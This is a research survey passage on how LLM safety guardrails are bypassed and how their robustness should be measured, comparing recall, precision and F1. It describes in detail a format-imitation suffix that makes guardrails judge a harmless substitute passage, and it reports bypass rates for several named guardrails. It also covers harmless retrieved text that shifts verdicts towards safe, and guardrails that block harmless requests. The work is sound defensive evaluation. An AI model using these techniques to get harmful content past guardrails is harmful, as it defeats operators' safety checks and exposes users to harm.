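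*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on prefixes against guard models, covers guardrails that check the main model's answers.

### Why added text can matter at all

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that they have the same remedy. A programmer can mark a value as data, and a database engine will then never run it as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C describes such measures as trying to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and thinks that prompt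 injection may never be fully preventable.

A guardrail gives its verdict as the next token it predicts. The developer's policy, the question and the untrusted text all come before that token in one stream, and each can change its probability.

Some of this sensitivity is deliberate. Inan and colleagues wanted developers to be able to change Llama Guard's policy by editing its prompt, so in some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to safe. These examples trained Llama Guard to pass harmful text if the surrounding prompt did not prohibit it. A publisher of adult fiction, for example, can drop the category on sexual content. But the verdict therefore depends on text outside the passage under review, and an attacker wants to change it in the same way by adding text inside the passage.

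A guardrail built on a language model can do more than label text. Before it was trained as a guardrail, the Llama 2 model behind Llama Guard produced malformed text when Inan and colleagues gave it a classification prompt. After the training it produced verdicts, but they caution that it may still write unsafe material if someone prompts it as a chatbot. They also warn about prompt injection attacks that "alter or bypass its intended use".

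Some developers try to separate the policy from the untrusted text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about text under a developer's policy, can take the policy in a system message and the text in a user message. OpenAI trained it to follow the system message when the two conflict. This boundary is stronger than a plain-text label, but it still depends on what the model learned in training.

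### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter varies the added text.

| If the guardrail… | A bare instruction should… | Imitation of its input format should… | Plain harmless text should… |
|---|---|---|---|
| obeys instructions in the text | work | add little | fail |
| carries out a different task | fail | work, unless the text it now judges is harmful | fail |
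| gives a lower score because of harmless surroundings | do little | work only as far as it adds harmless text | work |

More than one explanation could be true of the same guardrail, and different guardrails could fail for different reasons.

Kanwat's October 2026 study of guardrails that judge the wrong text contains the closest thing to a direct comparison. Kanwat fixed the predictions and procedure before the main run, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. The main run tested Shieldstral on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Without an attack, Shieldstral scored 75 of the requests above 0.9. Kanwat added various texts after each of these 75 and counted how many then scored below a threshold of 0.5.

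| Text added after the request | Flagged requests that then passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard what came before | 0% |
| Neutral filler of similar length | 0% |
| Partial imitations of the input format | 0% to 9% |
| A complete imitation | 100% |
| A complete imitation with the instruction added | 92% |

### Obeying an instruction

The instruction failed on all 75 requests, but with a sample of that size, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. The last row is better evidence that Shieldstral wasn't following the attacker's instruction. If it were, adding the instruction to the imitation should have helped the attack, or at least not weakened it, but Shieldstral caught a few more requests.

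False reassurance got somewhat more flagged content past the guardrail than a plain instruction did. In a later test on 200 flagged items, Kanwat added four kinds of text claiming that a check had already found the content safe. Between 6% and 19% of the items passed, compared with 96% for the complete imitation of the format.

Kanwat added a line to Shieldstral's policy telling the guardrail to ignore any instructions in the text, and found that it made no difference to the bypass rate. This would be expected if the attack doesn't depend on an instruction.

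OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user message tries to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition holds. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did worse on this test than the general-purpose models they came from. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.639 for the original model. The larger version scored 0.728, compared with 0.780. The additional training that turned the models into classifiers had therefore made them more vulnerable to this attack. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain this pattern.

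However, the test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI says is not their intended use. When Kanwat tested the 20-billion-parameter model as a guardrail, the most effective instruction-only text got 6.2% of flagged items past it. In a separate check on 30 requests, a direct order to give the safe label worked on 20% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 37%. The model's hijacking score is therefore a poor guide to how often orders change its verdicts.

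Kanwat's instructions were also short. The jailbreak templates that Bassani and Sanchez tested are much more elaborate, so some of them may still work because the guardrail follows their instructions.

### Carrying out a different task

According to Kanwat, the complete imitation works because it leads Shieldstral to do the job it was trained for on the wrong text. Shieldstral judges a harmless passage supplied by the attacker and correctly finds it safe, so the harmful request goes through to the main model unchanged.

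The median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016, and the highest score under attack was 0.469. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, since 84% of the attacked requests would still have passed at 0.1.

If this explanation is right, the verdict should depend on how harmful the attacker's substitute passage is. Kanwat tested this on 39 requests by changing the passage and keeping the imitation the same. All 39 passed with a harmless passage, and none passed with a passage that Shieldstral flagged when it was submitted alone. This result is hard to reconcile with the guardrail obeying an instruction to give a safe verdict, because such an instruction should have worked with either passage.

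The result was less clear for a borderline passage that Shieldstral scored at 0.03 on its own. When the passage was part of an attack, the median score was 0.71 and only 33% of the requests passed. The original request evidently still affected the score, which should have stayed near 0.03 if the guardrail had judged only the substitute passage.

Kanwat made the comparison on 39 requests only after the planned test proved invalid, because the passage chosen as the harmful one for the main run turned out to be borderline. In a larger test, Kanwat then tried 40 passages, covering the full range of scores, on 150 flagged requests. Passages that scored below 0.1 on their own got the requests through 98% of the time, and passages above 0.9 never did. The rank correlation between a passage's score and its success was −0.84, with a confidence interval from −0.93 to −0.67. Kanwat had predicted a correlation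 of −0.8 or stronger and a steady decline in success as the passages became more harmful. The correlation met the prediction, although its interval includes weaker values, but the decline was not steady.

All of this evidence comes from the guardrail's behaviour. Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside the model by copying internal values from one run into another, but this showed only that the model forms its verdict at the last position in the input, which is consistent with all of the explanations.

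The effect depended heavily on placement. The same imitation got 100% of the flagged requests past Shieldstral when placed after the request, but only 15% (interval 8% to 24%) when placed before it. Kanwat suggests that a guardrail tends to judge the last complete task in its input. Coming last was not enough by itself, since the neutral filler also came last and had no effect, and it was not strictly necessary, since the imitation sometimes worked when placed before the request.

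The 100% figure for Shieldstral is easy to misuse because it describes a suffix, while the corresponding figure for an injection prefix is 15%. The 100% figure is also the highest of Kanwat's main results for Shieldstral. An attack of the same kind succeeded 70.9% of the time on 300 flagged items from six public sources, with harmless passages drawn from a pool and a flagging threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

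A guardrail can also stop classifying altogether. Young found that Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote harmful content in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. These percentages cover the whole test, so they don't show which kinds of added text caused the change. Shieldstral kept labelling but labelled the wrong thing. An application that expects a verdict could recognise that harmful content isn't one, but a false "safe" from Shieldstral looks the same as a correct one.

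### Five guardrails compared

Kanwat then tested imitation on five guardrails, using 600 harmful items each for four of them and 200 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which was available only through a paid service. The percentages below are bypass rates.

| Guardrail | Strongest instruction alone | Imitation of the guardrail's own format | Strongest imitation with a harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 7.0% | 71.7% | 13.6% |
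| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.9% | 100% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 20.2% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.7% | 81.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6.2% | 71.7% | 9.4% |

Kanwat chose the imitations in the middle column before running anything on the test items. Picking the best of 52 variants for each guardrail afterwards gave rates between 93.4% and 100%. The middle column is the fairer summary, because picking the best result afterwards somewhat overstates an attack's success.

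For every guardrail except ShieldGemma, the low rates in the last column support the idea that the guardrail judges the substituted passage. The imitation that got 84.3% of items past ShieldGemma with a harmful passage got 83.3% past it with a harmless one, so the content of the passage made almost no difference. Kanwat concludes that ShieldGemma's failure is closer to general evasion. ShieldGemma was also the only guardrail on which instructions exceeded the 10% limit Kanwat had predicted for all five. It had initially flagged few of the harmful items. If many of those were only just above the threshold, almost any disturbance could have pushed them below it, though Kanwat did not test this.

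The explanation fits Llama Guard 3 only in part. Harmless text placed after the request, without imitation, got 41.2% of flagged items past it, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Adding imitation raised the rate to 100%, an increase of up to 59 points. The guardrail's instructions also contribute, because they limit the assessment to the user's last message. When something that looks like a later message appears, judging that message is close to what the developer asked for. Kanwat therefore treats the failure as as much a gap in the task specification as an error in reading the input.

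Qwen3Guard's instructions have the same gap, but it was much harder to bypass. Only 8 of the 52 variants got more than half of its flagged items through, compared with 44 for Llama Guard 3, and generic imitations never had a bypass rate above 18.3%. Only far more complete imitations bypassed it reliably. Harmless filler of the same length had a bypass rate of 4.7%, so the added length does not explain their success.

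The result for gpt-oss-safeguard shows that placing the policy in a separate system message does not prevent the attack. Kanwat's account of the failure is less certain here, because the variant that reached 100% also contained an instruction, and its effect can't be separated from that of the imitation. The imitation in the table contained no instruction and still had a bypass rate of 71.7%.

Both the form and the placement of injected text affect a guardrail's verdict. Bare instructions had little effect on four of the five guardrails, so a test set of short commands to ignore the policy would make most of them look robust. Recall measured with injected text before the request does not establish recall with the text after it. Kanwat's direct comparison of the two positions covers one guardrail and 75 English requests, so the size of the difference could well vary between models.

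Text before a request can also strengthen the effect of text after it. On ShieldGemma, the imitation had a bypass rate of 73.6% when it followed the request and 100% when harmless text also came before the request.

### Harmless surrounding text

*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, analyzes harmful prompts that the classifier missed. Several of them put the request inside an elaborate story or role-play, and the paper suggests that the length and sophistication of the narrative "appear to dilute the harm signal". This plausibly explains some of the errors, but a story changes the apparent purpose of a request as well as adding words to it. An experiment to isolate the effect of the added text would need text that has no bearing on whether the request is acceptable.

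*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common design in which an application looks up documents related to a question and gives both to the main model. The study collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public sets and retrieved five English Wikipedia passages for each. Five models then judged every query twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models with a guardrail prompt.

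The passages came before the question in the combined text, so each harmful query had a harmless prefix that nobody had written as an attack.

She et al. call a change of verdict between the two conditions a flip. When used as input guardrails, the five models flipped on an average of 10.9% of the queries, ranging from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

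Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It flipped on 24% of the queries, and about 90% of those flips were for the worse. All the queries were harmful, so the loss of recall follows directly:

newly missed ≈ 0.24 × 0.90 = 21.6% of queries

newly caught ≈ 0.24 × 0.10 = 2.4% of queries

fall in recall ≈ 21.6 − 2.4 = 19.2 percentage points

This large loss came from text with no hostile purpose. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 3 was the most robust of the three Llama Guards, so the results don't show that newer versions are more robust.

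These results don't yet prove that harmless text pulls the score towards safe. A guardrail that catches most harmful queries is already right about most of them, so even random changes to its verdicts would mostly make it worse. Harmless queries are a better check. She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries from two sets of questions that guardrails tend to flag by mistake. The models flipped on about 14%, and this time only 33% of the flips were for the worse. The other two thirds went from flagged to passed, the same direction as most of the flips on harmful queries.

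She et al. call this a benign-context bias. They suggest that guardrails may have learned to associate informative prose with safe content, or that more complicated inputs make them less certain, so they default to safe. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct. The documents reduced false alarms but increased misses, much as a higher threshold would. The developer had not chosen this tradeoff, which was a bad one for harmful queries.

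One harmless passage was enough to change many verdicts, and further passages added few flips. She and colleagues therefore doubt that length is the main cause, since a longer prefix should have a greater effect if the harmless text simply diluted the request. But in two models, the direction of the flips changed with length. On harmful queries, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips were from unsafe to safe with one passage, compared with 94.7% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. On these two models, a single passage seems mainly to have made the verdicts less stable, while a longer prefix pushed them towards safe.

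The relevance of the passages had no consistent effect. Randomly chosen articles caused fewer verdict flips than relevant ones for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2.

Output guardrails were also unstable. The researchers collected 54,179 answers from eight models and had the guardrails judge each one with and without the documents in the user's message. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. The researchers labelled 200 flips by hand, 150 on harmful queries and 50 on harmless ones. They judged 64% of the flips on harmful queries to be for the worse, but 46.5% of all 200 went from safe to unsafe. The documents therefore seem to shift verdicts on answers in both directions, while the shift towards safe is clearest when the guardrail judges the request itself.

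She et al. also told the guardrails that the input might contain retrieved documents and that they should ignore them. This reduced the number of flips for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips made the verdict worse. If the guardrails had merely misunderstood which text to judge, the instruction should have helped more. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more time to reason reduced its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on input and 1.5 on output.

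An attacker can choose the text that accompanies a request instead of relying on the documents a search engine returns. Kanwat's neutral filler, a single fixed text placed after the request, got nothing past Shieldstral. But a search that could choose among harmless texts got 35 of 50 flagged requests past it without imitating the format. In all 35, at least some of the harmless text came before the request.

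## The case for judging guardrails by recall under attack

The attacks described so far all aim to make the guardrail miss a harmful request. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flags, so every miss lowers it. If attackers are the reason for having a guardrail, the first number to look at is its recall on harmful requests to which attackers have added text.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) defend a broader version of this view in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ranked 14 open guardrails by recall on 79,331 texts because they consider passing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, ranked first, with a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.69. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had the second-highest precision, 0.81, but its recall was only 0.25, so it missed three quarters of the harmful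 texts.

The study does not estimate how much harm either type of error causes, and its texts contain no injections, so it supports using recall in general but does not measure recall under attack. The argument for recall is stronger when there is an attacker, because it then depends less on judging which error does more harm. Attackers add text to harmful requests, while other users' harmless requests stay the same, so a guardrail that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests before the attack will still block 1% during it. The attack only reduces detection of harmful requests, and recall and the miss rate are the only standard measures that depend on those requests alone.

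### A balanced example

Suppose a guardrail with a false positive rate of 1% receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and an attack cuts its recall from 0.95 to 0.45. The last column of the table shows a different guardrail that is not under attack and blocks every harmless request.

| | Before the attack | Under attack | A guardrail that blocks every harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
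| Hits | 950 | 450 | 890 |
| Misses | 50 | 550 | 110 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Under attack, misses rise from 50 to 550, but precision only falls from 0.99 (950 ÷ 960) to 0.98 (450 ÷ 460). With only 10 false alarms, precision would still be 0.91 if the attack had left just 100 hits.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise warns that systems that predict risks in software agents can have high precision without detecting most of the risks. In Young's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21.8% of 935 harmful prompts (about 204) and 2.7% of 510 harmless ones (about 14). Its precision was therefore about 0.94, although it missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts.

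F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.62 under attack, but a developer cannot tell from F1 alone which error grew, because the guardrail in the last column also has an F1 of 0.62. The first guardrail lets through more than half of the harmful requests, while the one in the last column is unusable for honest customers, so they need opposite repairs.

F1 is a sensible metric when a single number has to summarise performance on a mixed set, because it reflects both missed threats and wrongly blocked harmless traffic. It is less suitable for measuring the effect of an attack, which changes only the missed threats. Many researchers still prefer it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that review a model's reasoning, calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that its developers keep updating, reports F1 throughout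 because it covers both kinds of error.

Measures that don't depend on a threshold can hide misses. In the injection test in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a small model, Tev1-0.8B, had an AUROC of 0.933 but caught only 12 of the 125 attacks at the threshold of 0.5 (9 of the 65 attempts to extract a secret and 3 of the 60 attempts to hijack instructions). GuardBench, a public ranking of guardrails on 40 datasets, uses F1 instead of the area under the precision-recall curve because its developers found that the area gives too much weight to precision.

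### Test sets that contain only attacks

Because precision is always 1 on an attack-only set if the guardrail flags anything, F1 becomes a function of recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall)

| Recall on an attack-only set | The same result as F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

When precision is 1, F1 is higher than recall unless recall is 0 or 1. The gap is largest, at 17 percentage points, when recall is about 0.41. F1 also shrinks the differences between good guardrails. A guardrail with a recall of 0.90 misses half as many attacks as one with a recall of 0.80, but their F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.89.

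Converting recall to F1 doesn't change how the guardrails rank, since a higher recall always gives a higher F1. But the result is misleading when it is averaged with F1 scores from mixed sets or read as the share of attacks caught.

Oblakov and colleagues tested their own guardrail, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, once on 156 Russian requests that they had held back until the model was finished. All 156 were attacks: 120 jailbreaks, 22 prompt injections and 14 other attempts. The model caught every prompt injection but missed 12 jailbreaks and 2 of the other attempts, which gave it a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.953.

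The effect was larger on the 85 harmful answers in the same test. The guardrail flagged 66 of them, which gives a recall of 0.776 and an F1 of 0.874. A reader who mistook the F1 for the share of harmful answers caught would expect about 11 misses, but the guardrail missed 19.

### Thirty-five guardrails in one comparison

A separate measure would matter less if guardrails with good ordinary scores also held up well under attack. In the largest relevant comparison, published in September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 openly released guardrails on 44 datasets in nineteen groups, sixteen of them public. They used the same testing software throughout and each guardrail's published prompt format. Seven of the groups contain no harmless items, but recall on those groups is not always recall under attack. For example, the requests in SimpleSafetyTests carry no attack text.

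For the overall ranking, Oblakov and colleagues score each dataset that has both harmful and harmless items by the harmonic mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate. They score datasets without harmless items by recall alone. They then combine the scores within each group and take the geometric mean of the nineteen groups. They use neither precision nor F1 in the ranking.

They also published separate results for fifteen of the guardrails. Aegis 2.0 is a public English moderation set with harmful and harmless prompts. The English injection set has 4,417 items, all attacks. S-Eval is a public benchmark with a separate set of attack prompts.

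| Guardrail | F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts | Recall on English injections | Recall on S-Eval attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and Shieldstral have the same F1 on ordinary prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B would miss about 100 of every 1,000 English injections and Shieldstral about 260. On the S-Eval attacks, the difference is 34 points. Converting the injection results to F1 would hide some of the gap. Shieldstral's recall of 0.74 becomes an F1 of 0.85, the same as its score on Aegis 2.0, so its weakness against injections would not be visible in a table of F1 scores.

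Model size does not explain the difference, because the smaller YuFeng model caught 87% of the injections with a fifth as many parameters as Shieldstral.

The larger YuFeng model flagged 3% of the harmless requests in a Russian test set, compared with 4% for Shieldstral, so it was not simply flagging more of everything. When Oblakov and colleagues altered the surface form of the requests, YuFeng flagged 3% and Shieldstral 8%. YuFeng also did much better on OR-Bench, a benchmark that penalises needless blocking, with a group score of 0.870 against 0.377. But Shieldstral scored higher on XSafety, another mixed set.

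On S-Eval, the larger YuFeng model's recall rose from 0.81 on plain harmful prompts to 0.95 on attack prompts, while Shieldstral's fell from 0.73 to 0.61. YuFeng may be treating the wording of the attacks as a sign of danger, as MD-Judge did with jailbreak templates. Recall on an attack-only set has the weakness that it rewards this behaviour, whether or not the guardrail has detected the harm in the request itself.

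Oblakov and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they built four of the 35 guardrails. They also assembled the injection set, which has the same items in Russian and English. They ran each guardrail once, and no third party has repeated the comparison. They concede that a competitor's unexpectedly low score may result from how they connected its guardrail to the testing software.

These are good reasons to distrust narrow margins, such as the 0.0012 between HiveTraceGuard-Pro and Shieldstral in the overall ranking. They are weaker reasons to doubt the 16-point gap between YuFeng and Shieldstral. The team built neither model, the gap is far too large to be sampling error on 4,417 items, and the public S-Eval set shows a difference in the same direction. A fault in connecting Shieldstral to the software is still possible, but it would have to have distorted the attack results without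 affecting the Aegis 2.0 score.

Shieldstral's developers tested it on 16 benchmarks in *Shieldstral* (2026) and reported an F1 of 91.3% on an additional test of how well it adapts to new policies. That score did not indicate how often imitations of Shieldstral's input format would get past it in Kanwat's tests.

### Recall without an attack is not enough

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that measuring recall only on plain harmful requests, which are easier to collect, is not enough. Its test queries are based on AI regulations from 13 jurisdictions, cover 13 language settings and have three levels of difficulty. Seed queries break a rule openly. Refined queries hide the same intent in professional or bureaucratic language, and attack-enhanced queries add adversarial text to the end of refined queries.

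Zhao and colleagues' guardrail, BabelGuard-1.5B, tied with gpt-oss-safeguard on the seed queries, both with an F1 of 0.85.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | BabelGuard-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, seed queries | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Recall, seed queries | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate, seed queries | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Recall, refined queries | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Recall, attack-enhanced queries | 0.43 | 0.52 |

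Without an attack, gpt-oss-safeguard had higher recall than BabelGuard at both levels. With the added text, its recall dropped by 29 points and fell below BabelGuard's, which dropped by only 5. A developer who chose by clean recall would have picked the guardrail with lower recall under attack.

BabelGuard had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues trained it on data from the same process that produced the test. Its 9-point lead might disappear on someone else's attacks. The labels are also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time on average. But BabelGuard's training cannot explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's recall fell from 0.72 to 0.43, and that drop is enough to show that clean recall is a poor substitute for recall under attack.

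An average over very different attacks can mislead in the same way. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compared guardrails on many datasets, found that a defence's performance could vary widely with the style of attack.

### The guardrail that flags everything

A program that labels every input unsafe would get perfect recall on every attack-only test. Oblakov and colleagues accept this objection and say readers should consider recall on their injection and S-Eval sets together with how often a guardrail blocks harmless text.

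Real guardrails behave enough like this program for the objection to matter in practice. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 1B had a recall of 0.44 on attack-enhanced queries, slightly above gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.43. Anyone choosing by that number alone would prefer Llama Guard. Yet on refined queries it flagged 47% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them, while gpt-oss-safeguard's false positive rate rounded to zero.

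*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar case among injection detectors. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of the attacks and ProtectAI's classifier caught 88.8%, but Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 69.0% of the harmless inputs, compared with 7.0% for ProtectAI's classifier. The paper attributes these false alarms to documentation and how-to text, whose ordinary instructions look like injected ones when the detector is not given the user's question.

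Developers can also raise recall by changing which labels count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall from 0.84 to 0.47 and moved the guardrail from first place to tenth. Their totals imply that this choice produced about 16,200 additional hits and 14,100 additional false alarms, raising the false positive rate from 7% to 46%. They consider the additional false alarms justified for safety-critical applications.

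The 46% probably overstates the problem. All the harmless texts came from one dataset, and Harsh and colleagues labelled them with an automatic toxicity score, treating anything up to 0.5 as safe. With a cut-off of 0.3, the harmful share of the whole benchmark would have been 90.6% instead of 54.7%. About four fifths of the "safe" texts therefore scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and some of the false alarms may have been reasonable because the texts were mildly toxic.

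F1 penalizes indiscriminate flagging less than its supporters suggest. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the texts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.547 and an F1 of 0.71. Eight of the fourteen guardrails had a lower F1.

Oblakov and colleagues found the same thing with real models. On the English part of XSafety, the highest F1 in the suite, 96.0 out of 100, went to a guardrail that flagged every harmless item. Two others with false positive rates of 0.975 and 1.000 scored 73.0 and 71.7. None of the 31 guardrails with false positive rates below 0.95 scored above 67.5. A guardrail that flags every harmless item can score 96.0 only if at least 92% of the items are harmful, so there were too few harmless items for false alarms to reduce F1 by much.

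Giving recall more weight inside a combined score makes this worse. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that debates a text before judging it, reports recall and F2, a relative of F1 that weights recall twice as heavily as precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

In the balanced example, F2 is 0.50 for the guardrail under attack, down from 0.96, and 0.76 for the guardrail that blocks every harmless request, so it separates the two cases, which F1 did not. But a program that flagged all 2,000 requests would have an F2 of 0.83, compared with an F1 of 0.67.

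Reporting the false positive rate separately answers the objection better than any of these combinations, because the program that flags everything has a false positive rate of 100%. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests 19 guardrails, reports recall, the false positive rate and F1. Zhao and colleagues report the same three measures and add recall under attack.

A program that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate. OpenAI's moderation service came close to this on the BabelSafe queries, with a false positive rate of 0.00 and a recall of 0.01 or less. Zhao and colleagues therefore highlight the best false positive rates only among guardrails with a recall of at least 0.5. A developer can apply the same precaution in reverse by first discarding the guardrails that block too many of the application's own harmless requests, then choosing among the rest by recall under attack.

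## The case for precision and few false alarms

Most people never attack the chat assistants they use, so nearly everything a guardrail checks is harmless. Even a low false positive rate can then produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. A company running a guardrail on ordinary traffic may therefore care more about precision than about a few more points of recall.

### Precision when attacks are rare

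Suppose a guardrail reads one million requests, and one in a thousand is harmful. Its recall is 0.95 and its false positive rate is 1%. Together, these would be a strong result in most published comparisons.

- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, it flags 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it flags 9,990.
- Precision = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 0.087, or 8.7%.

There are more than ten false alarms for every hit. The general formula uses the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful:

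precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The ratio of hits to false alarms is simpler:

hits ÷ false alarms = (harmful requests ÷ harmless requests) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, this ratio is (1 ÷ 999) × (0.95 ÷ 0.01), or about 0.095. An alert is as likely to be real as false when the ratio is 1, which requires a false positive rate of 0.95 ÷ 999, or about 0.095%. When attacks are rare and recall is high, the false positive rate must be roughly as low as the base rate for half of the alerts to be real.

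| False positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.5% |

Better recall barely improves precision. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16.0%.

Shire and Kim (2026) made the same calculation for detectors they had trained, in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors. Their best one, built on the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set that was about half attacks. Its precision would be 0.893 if one input in ten were an attack, and 0.070 if one in a thousand were. They call the lower base rate realistic but did not measure it, and the real rate probably differs a great deal between a public chatbot and a company's internal search tool. If one request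 in a hundred were harmful, the guardrail in the example would have a precision of 49%.

### What false alarms cost

If the application blocks everything the guardrail flags, 9,990 harmless requests in the example go unanswered. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a main model's needless refusal by rephrasing, or the model may work out the meaning later, but a blocked request never reaches the model.

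The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. A software agent whose guardrail checks 100 tool outputs during a task has the same chance of being interrupted. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, so a security engineer whose questions resemble attacks may find the assistant almost unusable while most other users notice nothing.

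A company can send flagged requests to human reviewers instead of blocking them. At two minutes each, the 10,940 alerts in the example would take about 365 hours to read, including 333 hours on harmless requests. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may begin to dismiss them unread. If that happens, nobody will act on the attacks the guardrail catches, even though its measured recall is still 0.95.

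A company may eventually switch off a guardrail that raises too many false alarms, which brings its recall to zero. Over a year, a guardrail with a recall of 0.70 that stays on will stop far more attacks than one with a recall of 0.95 that is switched off after a month. This is the strongest argument for precision, because it applies even to someone who cares only about stopping attacks.

*PromptShield* (2025), which presents an injection detector, reports that Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 22.8% of attacks at a setting where it wrongly blocked 3% of harmless inputs. PromptShield's developers doubt that any model provider would be keen to deploy such a detector. If one in a thousand inputs were an attack, Prompt-Guard would raise about 131 false alarms for every attack it caught.

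### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Over-defence is flagging harmless text because it contains words or layout typical of attacks. For example, ProtectAI's second injection detector labels a programmer's question about whether they can ignore a warning in their code as an injection. Many attacks contain the word "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test set called NotInject to measure how often over-defence happens.

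Li and Liu first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini filtered the list, and three people with security expertise rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks. The words with high average ratings became the trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of them. After checks by a model and by hand, the set had 339 sentences, 113 for each number of trigger words. They include everyday questions, technical queries, requests for creative writing and 84 multilingual items.

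NotInject contains nothing harmful, so a detector that let every prompt through would get a perfect score. Li and Liu therefore also tested each detector on attacks and on ordinary harmless prompts, using two public datasets for each.

| Model | Recall on attacks | False positive rate, ordinary prompts | False positive rate, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
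| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

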